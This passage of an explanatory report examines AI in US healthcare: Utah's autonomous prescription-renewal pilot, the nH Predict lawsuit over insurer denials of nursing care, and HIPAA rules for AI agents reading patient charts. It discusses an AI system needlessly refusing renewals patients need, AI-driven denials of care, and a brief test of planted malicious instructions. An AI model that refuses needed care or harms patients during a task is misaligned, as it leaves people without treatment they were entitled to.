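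Until the patient takes the first tablet, cancelling a mistaken renewal is much like undoing a soft deletion, because the error hasn't yet caused any loss. This part of the recovery window may last only an hour if the pharmacy fills the prescription that afternoon.

The pharmacist is the last professional who can stop the error before the patient takes the drug. Doctronic has to label its renewals as AI-generated, and a pharmacist can sometimes check things that the software cannot. Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before dispensing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. But a blood pressure reading won't reveal last week's stomach bleed. If the pharmacist sees only the dispensing history, the apixaban renewal will look normal to him, as it did to the AI.

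After the first dose, her body has to clear the drug. In most people, about half the apixaban in the blood is gone after 12 hours, so if she stops at once and doesn't bleed, the error may do no lasting harm. If she does bleed, a hospital can give her clotting factors to counter the drug. These may stop the bleeding but cannot restore brain tissue it has already destroyed. Many other drugs on Doctronic's list have no antidote. Correcting her record will prevent the next dose but won't reverse the effects of those she has already taken.

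The timing of a doctor's review therefore matters as much as whether it happens. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises that in phase 2 a doctor will review each prescription soon after the system issues it, but the original agreement sets no deadline. If the review happened the next morning, the patient might have taken one or two tablets. After a month, she could have taken about 60, since patients usually take apixaban twice a day. In phase 3, doctors would not review 90–95% of renewals unless someone raised a concern.

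Even after a serious bleed, the error might stay hidden, because her doctors could easily see a second bleed as a return of the first. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic logs the system's decisions, but the logs help only once somebody suspects that a renewal was at fault.

For cases like this, the office has proposed that the system ask about bleeding, recent procedures and other risky drugs before each refill of a blood thinner. A yes to any question would send the case to a doctor. This would probably flag the woman's case in the example, if she understood the questions.

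### When refusing does the harm

Now suppose the hospital never stopped her apixaban. She still needs it, but her prescription has run out and the system refuses to renew it because of a minor inconsistency in her answers. Without the drug, a clot can form and cause a stroke, and the damage can be as permanent as the damage from a bleed. Stopping some other drugs on the list is also dangerous. For example, a patient with heart disease who suddenly stops taking metoprolol can have a heart attack.

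In its memorandum supporting the pilot, the Utah office cites estimates that link about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. It also cites a figure that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI system can respond in minutes. Requiring a doctor to review every request may prevent some wrong renewals but leave other patients without drugs they need.

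The argument is sound, but the figure of 125,000 deaths doesn't measure how many lives faster renewals would save, because it includes people who forget their tablets or decide not to take them. Even for people who run out, the outcome depends largely on what happens after a refusal. Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed, if the drug is on file with the pharmacy and is not a controlled substance.

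A small calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the probability that the drug is no longer right for the patient, and d the probability that a patient who still needs it goes without after a refusal. Assume for simplicity that a wrong renewal and a missed one cause the same average loss, L. Renewing then has an expected loss of q × L, and refusing has one of (1 − q) × d × L. Renewing is the safer choice if

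q < d / (1 + d).

If one in ten refused patients goes without, renewing is safer as long as q is below about 9%. If pharmacists and doctors can reduce that to one in a hundred, renewing is safer only if q is below about 1%. Fast access to a human therefore makes it safer for the system to refuse. An email address for technical support does much less to reduce d.

Renewing a prescription for only 30 days keeps a patient on a drug she probably needs while a doctor looks for the missing information, and it limits the number of doses she takes if the drug turns out to be unsuitable. It would not have protected the woman with the stomach bleed, because even the first tablet was dangerous for her.

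### The doctors' objections and the replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may have new side effects, take new drugs or need a different dose. Without reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

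Other groups share the first concern. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, where a doctor has to decide whether the drug caused it. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, warned of serious risks if AI works without physicians.

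The state answered the board within a day and refused to suspend the pilot. It argued mainly that a doctor reviewed every renewal, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. This is a good answer for phase 1, but the board's objection applies most strongly to later phases.

The office made a better argument in its memorandum two weeks later, pointing out that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full health record. A busy clinic may approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz went much further, calling the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a claim that neither the company's study nor the state's results can support.

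The office acknowledged that its comparison had limits. An emergency doctor who has no records can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Missing records also matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews, because the right decision depends on how the patient has changed over time. The office still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and patients could decline both. A strict requirement would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, who may need the service most.

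The board has since gained some influence. It now has a working group that reviews new proposals, and a physician it chooses will oversee the prescription reviews in Nolla's pilot.

### Who is liable

Each renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, though in the later phases that doctor may never have reviewed the case. In its FAQ, the office presents the named doctor as proof that a practitioner is accountable for every order. But under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on AI renewals, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or other healthcare providers.

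An injured patient can still sue Doctronic, because the agreement preserves all her legal remedies. But in May the office found that Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals.

Such a cap would have changed the company's incentives. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. With the invented figures used earlier for a clinical error (a 1% error rate and a 30% chance of recovery), a $200 cap would limit its expected payout to $1.40 per renewal, however badly the errors hurt patients. The office now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. TechTarget reported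 that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, still found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries.

### How device regulators grade software

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published a standard way to grade medical software by the consequences of an error. The grades go up to Category IV and depend on how serious the patient's situation is and what people do with the software's output.

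| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical if accurate and timely treatment is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. It is serious if timely treatment is important to prevent irreversible harm, and non-serious if treatment matters but such harm is unlikely. The output treats or diagnoses if someone acts on it immediately or soon. It drives management if it guides the next step in care, and informs management if it only adds information and triggers no prompt action.

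Doctronic's system fits more than one cell. In phase 1, its recommendation guides a doctor's decision, so it drives management. A blood pressure drug probably involves a serious situation, which puts its renewal in category II. Once the system can send the same renewal to a pharmacy on its own, its output leads directly to treatment and the category rises to III. A renewal of hay fever tablets would then be in category II, while apixaban for a patient at high risk of a stroke could reasonably be in category IV.

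Under the IMDRF's rules, software with several uses takes the highest category that applies to any of them. Phase 2 would therefore put the whole system in category III or IV, even if most of its renewals were for hay fever. Removing the riskiest drugs could lower the category, but reducing the error rate could not, because the matrix is based on the consequences of an error and doesn't include its probability or how many patients one flaw might affect. The categories are a shared framework and don't by themselves impose legal duties on Doctronic.

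### What the FDA requires and what it has said

US law has a narrower test for software that helps professionals make decisions. Congress decided in 2016 that some of this software is not a medical device, which frees it from the FDA's device rules. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
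3. It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains the conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends telling the professional about any missing information that could affect the recommendation. The FDA does not consider independent review realistic when an urgent decision leaves the professional no time for it.

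The revised guidance is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This could matter for renewals, where the software may offer a doctor only one course of action.

In phase 1, Doctronic's system might meet all four conditions. A doctor can review a recommendation that comes with a summary of the patient's answers, her dispensing history and the reason for the recommendation, but would have to trust the software if it showed only the word "renew". For the woman with the stomach bleed, the most useful part of the summary would be a clear note that the hospital's records are missing.

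Phase 2 would be much harder to fit within the exception. The system would send its decision to a pharmacy without first making a recommendation to a doctor, and a review the next day could not inform a decision that had already taken effect. Pharmacists are healthcare professionals too, but they would receive an order to fill, and the agreement does not require Doctronic to send them the reasoning behind it. Falling outside the exception would not automatically make the software illegal. The FDA would still have to decide whether it was a medical device and whether to enforce the rules.

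The agency has so far stayed out of the pilot. In January it declined to comment and said the issue was outside its regulatory purview, according to a Politico report summarised by Becker's Hospital Review. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that by July the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Neither response is a finding that the system is safe or that federal law permits it.

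Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm analysis, notes that the FDA has previously deferred to states whose laws allowed a practice. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer here too or later require authorisation. Utah can waive only its own rules, and under the agreement Doctronic remains subject to federal law and must obtain any federal permission it needs.

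## An insurer's forecasting tool and the denial of nursing care

Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people, can choose to get their benefits from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. When a Medicare Advantage patient leaves hospital but still needs daily nursing or rehabilitation, the insurer decides whether to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and when to stop paying. UnitedHealthcare, one of the three largest of these insurers, leaves much of this work to naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, acquired in 2020. NaviHealth's staff use a forecasting tool called nH Predict.

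In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They claim that nH Predict replaced doctors in deciding when to end payment. UnitedHealth replies that the tool helps people plan care and that only doctors deny coverage. If the plaintiffs are right, the denials are AI-driven actions rather than doctors' decisions made with advice from the tool. No court had ruled on the question by September 2026.

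Patients have a legal right to appeal, and most appeals over nursing care succeed. But few patients appeal, and those who win may already have gone home or spent their savings.

### What nH Predict forecasts

The tool compares a new patient with similar earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says the tool's estimates include how long the patient will stay, how much function she may regain, how much therapy she will need and where she is likely to go afterwards. Its database covers about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

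Such forecasts are useful for planning. If a patient will probably go home in two weeks, someone can order safety equipment and arrange help at home. But the average stay of similar patients may not match what one patient needs. Suppose half of the earlier patients with a certain fracture stayed 10 days and half stayed 24. The average is 17 days, which is too long for the first group and a week too short for the second. If some of the earlier stays ended because an insurer stopped paying, a tool trained on them would count those patients as having recovered sooner than they did.

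### From the forecast to the end of payment

According to UnitedHealth, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, first uses the forecast to help set a date for reviewing the stay. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the facility. Coordinators can approve more days but cannot refuse them, so they refer doubtful cases to a medical director, who is a doctor. If the medical director decides that the stay no longer meets Medicare's criteria for coverage, the patient receives a notice that payment will end. NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors.

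The plaintiffs describe the same steps very differently. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota summarises their allegations in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

| Step | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth says |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Sets how much care the insurer will cover | Helps plan the discharge and schedule reviews |
| Care coordinator | Has to follow the forecast or risk dismissal | Uses her own clinical judgement and cannot deny care |
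| Medical director | The tool replaces the doctor's decision | Reviews each patient's records without relying on the tool |
| After a successful appeal | The insurer soon issues another denial | (not addressed in its account of the tool) |

Outside sources offer some support for the claim that staff were pressured. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, or about five hours for a 20-day forecast. If the target applied to the average of many stays, however, it would leave more room in individual cases. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) write that an earlier inquiry documented ways insurers' employees may have been pressed to follow machine recommendations. The insurers all insisted that humans made the final denials, but human review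 adds little protection if the reviewer routinely defers to the machine.

Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the forecast can affect when payment ends. Suppose two patients have the same needs, but one has a forecast of 14 days and the other 21. If the coordinator schedules each review for the forecast date, the first patient faces a possible denial a week earlier. That patient could lose a week of care even if a doctor judges both cases carefully and without seeing either forecast. UnitedHealth says that coordinators remain responsible for the schedule, so the effect depends on how often they depart from the suggested date.

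UnitedHealth's public position on the tool has also become more detailed. In its 2025 ruling, the court recorded that the company denied any use of nH Predict. In its 2026 brief, the company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool during nursing stays and says that in May 2023 they stopped using it for admission requests. The court may have shortened a narrower denial, in which the company said only that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

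### What the court has decided

Medicare patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let them proceed anyway, partly because going without care can cause an injury that a later payment cannot repair. He also relied on two allegations, which he had to treat as true at that stage. One was that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins. The other was that it pays the few claims that approach the final level, so that no patient gets a decision to take to court.

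Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these insurers decide coverage. The two remaining claims concern UnitedHealthcare's contract documents, in which the company said that its clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. This makes the case narrower than its publicity suggests. The plaintiffs could win by proving that software made the decisions, and UnitedHealth could win by proving that doctors did, regardless of how accurate the software's forecasts were.

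In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth (*Order*, 2026). Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins did not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs' experts will find it harder to test the tool's accuracy. She deferred the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

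Elkins (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September she extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming their experts to 14 October 2026 and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). With delays like these, patients of this age may die before their case is resolved. Carol Clemens and William Hull had sued in their own names but now appear through their estates in the list of parties in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

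### What the appeal figures measure

The lawsuit became known for claiming that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", which Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reported in 2023. The figure is the share of appealed denials that the plaintiffs say ended in the patient's favour. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, they also claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but neither number is a court finding.

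The best independent figures come from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers. These insurers cover about 86% of people in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

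| Source | Denials covered | Appealed | Overturned, if appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken plaintiffs (allegation) | UnitedHealth's denials of care after hospital | About 0.2% | Over 90% |
| HEALTH CARE un-covered | All Medicare Advantage requests for advance approval, 2023 | About 12% | Over 80% |
| HHS OIG | Nursing facility admissions, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| HHS OIG | The same, naviHealth's denials only | Not stated | 97% |
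| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | The same, UnitedHealthcare only | Not stated | 99.7% |

The inspector general's figures support the plaintiffs' claim that most appeals succeed, but they don't measure nH Predict. They cover refusals to admit a patient, whereas Gene Lokken's insurer stopped paying during his stay. UnitedHealth says coordinators had also stopped using the tool for admissions a year earlier. High reversal rates predate naviHealth's work for UnitedHealthcare, which began in 2019. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016, according to the American Hospital Association's *OIG* (2018).

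The 95% success rate on appeal doesn't establish what share of all denials were wrong, because most denials were never appealed. Of every 1,000 admission denials in the inspector general's data, patients or their doctors appealed about 180 and won 171. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17%, if the other 820 were all correct, to 99%, if they were all wrong. The plaintiffs' numbers give an even wider range, from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

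The appeals can't fill this gap because patients don't appeal at random. A family with a strong case and a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal, which pushes the success rate up. A confused patient who lives alone may accept a denial that is plainly wrong. The success rate also depends on how an insurer treats appeals. The American Hospital Association reports that appeal success rates for rehabilitation hospitals, which provide more intensive therapy, ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. The insurer at 14% may have made better initial decisions, or it may have been less willing to reverse its denials.

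A successful appeal can also rest on records that the first reviewer never received. The reviewer may not be at fault in that case, but the patient still went without care. The inspector general concluded from the 95% that insurers had initially denied some patients care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern.

### A right to appeal and the chance of reversal

An insurer might point to the 95% success rate and claim that r, the chance of undoing an error in time, is close to 1. But an appeal first has to be filed, so a rough estimate is

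r = a × s × t

where a is the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal, s is the share of those who win, and t is the share of winners who get the decision before lasting harm. If wrongly denied patients appeal as often as everyone else, the inspector general's figures give 0.18 × 0.95, or about 17%, before any allowance for time. If half of the successful appeals come too late, r falls to about 9%. With the plaintiffs' figures it would be below 0.2%.

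The true value of a may be higher, since people with good cases have more reason to appeal. Still, doubling the number of appeals would raise r from 17% to 34% if the success rate stayed the same, while winning every current appeal would raise it only to 18%.

Time matters because missed nursing care is hard to make up later. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter reports that families in the named cases paid around $220,000 in total. Other plaintiffs went without care. The plaintiffs claim that the denials led to worse injuries, illness or death, but no court has established that they did.

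Whether a wrong denial of nursing care can be reversed can depend on the family's savings. Suppose an insurer stops paying for a stroke patient's care on Friday and reverses its decision the following Wednesday. If his daughter paid for the five days, a refund corrects most of the error. If she couldn't afford them, he has gone home and missed five days of therapy, and another patient may have his bed. He may also have fallen at home and broken a bone, which the later approval can't undo.

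One remedy is for the insurer to keep paying for care until the appeal is over. Tunheim's ruling mentions an earlier case in which the court found no irreparable harm because the patient's benefits had continued during the appeal. Like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, this prevents loss while someone can still object. The insurer would pay for some days that turn out to be unnecessary, but it could recover or absorb that expense much more easily than a patient could make up for missed rehabilitation. Continued payment doesn't help patients who never appeal or those whose admission the insurer refused from the start.

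If the plaintiffs are right about repeated denials, even a patient who wins an appeal may have to appeal again the next week. Knowing how much time passes between a successful appeal and the next notice ending coverage would help test this allegation, and the senators asked UnitedHealthcare for that information in their letter.

Winning in court would take even longer and bring only money. One measure of damages in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) is how much extra members paid for their insurance plans.

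### Who bears the consequences

The patient is the most obvious affected party. Her family may have to pay the bill or provide the care themselves, sometimes by giving up work. The nursing home has to choose between discharging her before its staff think she is ready and keeping her without knowing who will pay. If the insurer refuses to cover a nursing home stay from the start, the hospital may have to keep her in a bed that another patient needs.

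None of them operates nH Predict. UnitedHealth says families and nursing homes receive information from the tool, so some of them may see the forecast. But seeing a 17-day forecast doesn't let a daughter change the review date or check which earlier patients the tool used.

People who already live in nursing homes may be at particular risk. According to HHS OIG, insurers refused 40% of these residents' requests for skilled care, compared with 11% of other members' requests. Many of these residents are probably too ill to appeal alone.

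However, the affected parties can have their own reasons to want a longer stay. A nursing home earns money from each extra day, and UnitedHealth points out that Medicare doesn't cover the stay if the patient could get the same therapy effectively at home. Connole reports that the insurers' trade body, AHIP, criticised the inspector general for ignoring wide differences in the cost and quality of post-hospital care. These are good reasons to review long stays, but they don't justify making the patient bear the consequences of a wrong review.

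### Medicare's rule on individual decisions

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires insurers to judge whether care is medically necessary for the individual patient. According to Tunheim's ruling, the regulation requires the insurer to consider the patient's medical history, her doctors' recommendations and her clinical notes. A forecast based on other patients therefore can't be enough to deny care. An insurer could still use one to plan a discharge or schedule a review, as UnitedHealth says it does.

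Evidence on whether insurers follow the rule is indirect. According to the senators' letter, the inspector general has examined individual claims and found that large insurers denied post-hospital care that traditional Medicare would have approved. The letter also says that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent acquired naviHealth in 2020. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but the pandemic may also have affected the figures.

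The tool seems to be only part of the explanation. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of requests for nursing facilities in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, even though coordinators had reportedly stopped using nH Predict for these requests in between. If the tool had been causing many of the refusals, the rate should probably have fallen. UnitedHealthcare also refused 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, evidently without the algorithm, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. NaviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals, which Elkins accepted when she limited the documents the company had to produce.

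The inspector general urged CMS to collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled the request, and to investigate why insurers reverse so many denials. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations about nursing facilities. The extra data would show unusual denial rates, but not whether a doctor had relied on the patient's notes or on a forecast.

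An auditor could test this more directly by selecting stays where nH Predict and the treating doctor disagreed about how long the patient needed care, then checking which one the insurer followed. If payment usually ended near the forecast date regardless of the clinical notes, it would be hard to argue that the tool was only a guide. The Lokken case may produce some of this evidence, but Tunheim has already dismissed the claims that would have required him to decide whether UnitedHealth's use of the tool was reasonable.

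## What US health privacy law requires when an AI agent opens a patient record

An AI agent doesn't change a patient's record by opening it. Waghmare and Sufi proposed a labelling scheme that puts read-only tools in R0, the class an agent can use without asking. US health privacy law is stricter about reading, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

The main law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the detailed rules, which are in Parts 160 and 164 of Title 45 of the federal regulations. The Privacy Rule limits who may use and share health information. The Security Rule requires organisations to protect that information in electronic form, and the Breach Notification Rule sets out what they must do when health information reaches the wrong people.

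In a hypothetical case, a dermatology clinic uses an AI agent to book follow-up appointments. A doctor has removed a mole from a patient's back and written in the notes that the patient should return in six weeks. The agent opens the patient's chart, finds the instruction, checks the calendar and sends her a message offering a date. The agent uses a language model that runs on an AI company's servers. The chart also holds ten years of other records, including treatment for depression and an HIV test.

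### Which data and which organisations HIPAA covers

*Protected health information* (PHI) is individually identifiable health information held by an organisation that HIPAA covers. It can concern a person's past, present or future health, their care, or payment for that care, according to the law firm Holland & Hart's guide *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026). The note about the mole is PHI. The message offering an appointment date is also PHI because it connects a named person with a skin clinic. The clinic's list of empty slots isn't PHI because it concerns no patient.

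The clinic is a *covered entity*, a term that includes health plans, healthcare clearinghouses and providers that bill electronically. The AI company is a *business associate*, an outside firm that handles PHI on a covered entity's behalf. If the clinic bought the agent from a software firm that rents its model from the AI company, both firms are business associates. HHS can penalise both the clinic and its business associates directly. HIPAA has no category for the agent, so every duty falls on the clinic or the companies.

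A clinic can use a patient's PHI for treatment, payment and its own operations without her permission. She can ask the clinic to keep her information away from AI tools, but Holland & Hart note that it can generally refuse. She is therefore an affected party who may not know about the agent and has no general right to opt out of it.

### What the contract has to contain

Before the AI company receives any PHI, it has to sign a business associate agreement with the clinic. Without one, the disclosure is generally unlawful even if the clinic's purpose is treatment. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the agreement to:

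- state how the company may use and disclose the information, and rule out other uses
- require safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule
- require the company to report breaches and other unauthorised uses
- hold subcontractors to the same restrictions
- help the clinic give patients access to their records and correct them
- open the company's relevant books and practices to HHS
- require the company to return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible
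- let the clinic end the contract if the company commits a serious violation.

These terms predate language models and leave some questions open. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), another law firm's guide, advises settling who may use the inputs and outputs, how long the company keeps them, and whether it may reuse them. An AI company can delete a stored copy of the patient's notes, but if it has trained a model on them, removing their influence may require retraining it. Morgan Lewis recommends avoiding or limiting training on PHI unless the model operates in a closed environment that belongs to the clinic or was built for it.

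The contract also applies only to particular products. Companies sell the same model through consumer accounts, which typically have no agreement, and business accounts, which may have one. A doctor who uses the approved tool at work can make an unlawful disclosure by entering a single prompt containing patient information into the same chatbot on her own phone. CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* describes a similar mistake, in which an employee uploaded a patient spreadsheet to an unapproved AI tool. In *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, OpenAI tells organisations to confirm that they have the required agreements for the exact products and configuration before connecting a chatbot to hospital records.

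Even a good contract doesn't cover every part of a chart. A clinic generally needs the patient's specific authorisation before it can send an AI company *psychotherapy notes*, which a therapist writes about counselling sessions and keeps apart from the main record. A depression diagnosis in the ordinary chart doesn't count as a psychotherapy note. Records from addiction treatment programmes fall under a stricter federal rule, Part 2, which requires either the patient's consent or extra terms in the contract.

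### Reading a whole chart to find one date

Under the *minimum-necessary rule*, the clinic and the AI company must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose requires. Where the rule applies, an organisation can't use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it, according to Ohio State University's summary. To book the appointment, the agent needs the patient's name, her contact details and the doctor's instruction, but not her HIV test.

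The rule has an exception for treatment, but to rely on it the clinic would have to show that booking is treatment. The definition of treatment in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) includes coordinating and managing care, and arranging a visit that a doctor has ordered arguably qualifies. But booking could also count as general administration, which the regulations class under health care operations, where there is no such exception.

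Even if booking is treatment, the exception may not apply. The regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, exempts "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment". An AI company isn't a healthcare provider, so sending it the chart isn't a disclosure to a provider. When the agent searches the chart inside the clinic, the clinic is using the information, and the exemption doesn't mention uses. Summaries of the rule often omit this detail. Holland & Hart, for example, describe the limit as applying to purposes other than treatment, which would give the clinic more freedom than the regulation seems to.

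HHS guidance allows a hospital to give doctors and nurses access to whole records if its policy says so and explains why. A clinic could write a similar policy for its agent, but it would have trouble explaining why booking software needs more access than a human receptionist does.

The agent has to search the record for follow-up instructions because doctors write them in free text. A clinic can often avoid this by adding a field for the follow-up interval, such as "six weeks", and giving the agent access only to that field. Alternatively, software on the clinic's own computers could find the relevant sentence and send only that to the AI company. But too narrow a limit can cause mistakes. If a pathologist later finds melanoma and another doctor changes the interval from six weeks to one, an agent with access only to the first note will book the wrong date. The clinic should therefore work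 out what other information could change the booking and include that too.

In the expected-loss formula, this limit reduces L, the loss if an error stands. A leaked message about a six-week check reveals much less than a leaked chart. The reduction applies to every booking, including any where a leak goes unnoticed.

Access to patient records can depend on whether a request is labelled as "treatment". In January 2026, Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, and several healthcare organisations sued the data exchange company Health Gorilla and some of its clients. They allege that companies obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to need them for treatment, then used them for other purposes, such as finding clients for lawyers. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports that Health Gorilla denies the claims, while another defendant, GuardDog, admitted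 improper sharing and settled. A developer could weaken this safeguard without dishonest intent by setting an agent to label all its requests as treatment.

### Risk analysis, access and logs

The Security Rule requires the clinic and the AI company to assess the risks to the confidentiality of electronic PHI, its integrity (whether someone could wrongly change it) and its availability when people need it. Morgan Lewis recommends mapping every place that holds the data, even briefly. For the booking agent, these include the prompt, the AI company's logs, the calendar entry and the text message that may appear on the patient's locked phone. The clinic has to revisit the assessment, because a software update can send the data somewhere new without the clinic choosing it.

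The rule on access allows only "persons or software programs" with access rights and requires a unique identifier for each user. The agent should therefore have its own account. If it uses a doctor's login, the log will record its activity as hers, and it can open everything she can. Crane had a similar problem with excessive access at PocketOS, where a token created to manage web domains could also delete a database.

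An agent's access should also end when its task does. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an AI tool that joined an Ontario hospital meeting through an old calendar invitation. Sean Kelly, an executive at the security firm Imprivata, told Bettelheim that an agent should get credentials for one task and a limited time. Imprivata also commissioned a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The firm sells access controls and has an interest in alarming figures, but a hospital can't have assessed the risks of an agent it doesn't know about.

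Finally, the clinic needs systems that log activity and someone to review the logs. *A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks a user's role before releasing PHI, redacts text before and after the model processes it, and keeps a log that nobody can alter. In 107,800 runs on hospital discharge summaries, the design substantially reduced exposure and remained effective when the team planted malicious instructions in the text. A clinic using the design would still have to decide which details a booking agent's role permits it to see.

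HHS proposed a tougher Security Rule in January 2025. Among other changes, it would require organisations to encrypt PHI with few exceptions, keep an inventory of their technology and be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours of an incident. The new rule was still a proposal in February 2026, when the hospitals' trade body asked HHS to withdraw it. Holland & Hart's guide from June is still based on the existing rule.

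### When a disclosure counts as a breach

Suppose the agent sends the patient's whole chart to another patient with the same surname. Even if the mistake was made in good faith, the clinic must presume that it is a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The clinic's assessment must consider four factors listed in the regulations.

| Factor | What the clinic would ask | Evidence of low risk |
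|---|---|---|
| The information | How sensitive is it, and how easily could someone identify the patient? | The message contained only an appointment time |
| The recipient | Who received it? | The recipient was another clinic bound by HIPAA |
| Actual access | Did anyone acquire or view it? | The log shows that nobody opened the message |
| Mitigation | How far has the clinic reduced the risk? | The clinic withdrew the message from the portal |

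The chart names the patient and includes an HIV test, so the first factor counts heavily against the clinic. The recipient is a private individual with no duty of confidentiality. But the clinic might still rebut the presumption if it withdrew the message after ten minutes and the log shows that the recipient never opened it. A log is the best evidence that the clinic acted within the recovery window.

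The notification duties have narrow exceptions, including one for a staff member who opens the wrong record in good faith while doing her job and doesn't misuse what she sees. They also don't apply to information that was properly encrypted, as long as nobody obtained the key.

### Access that leaves no trace

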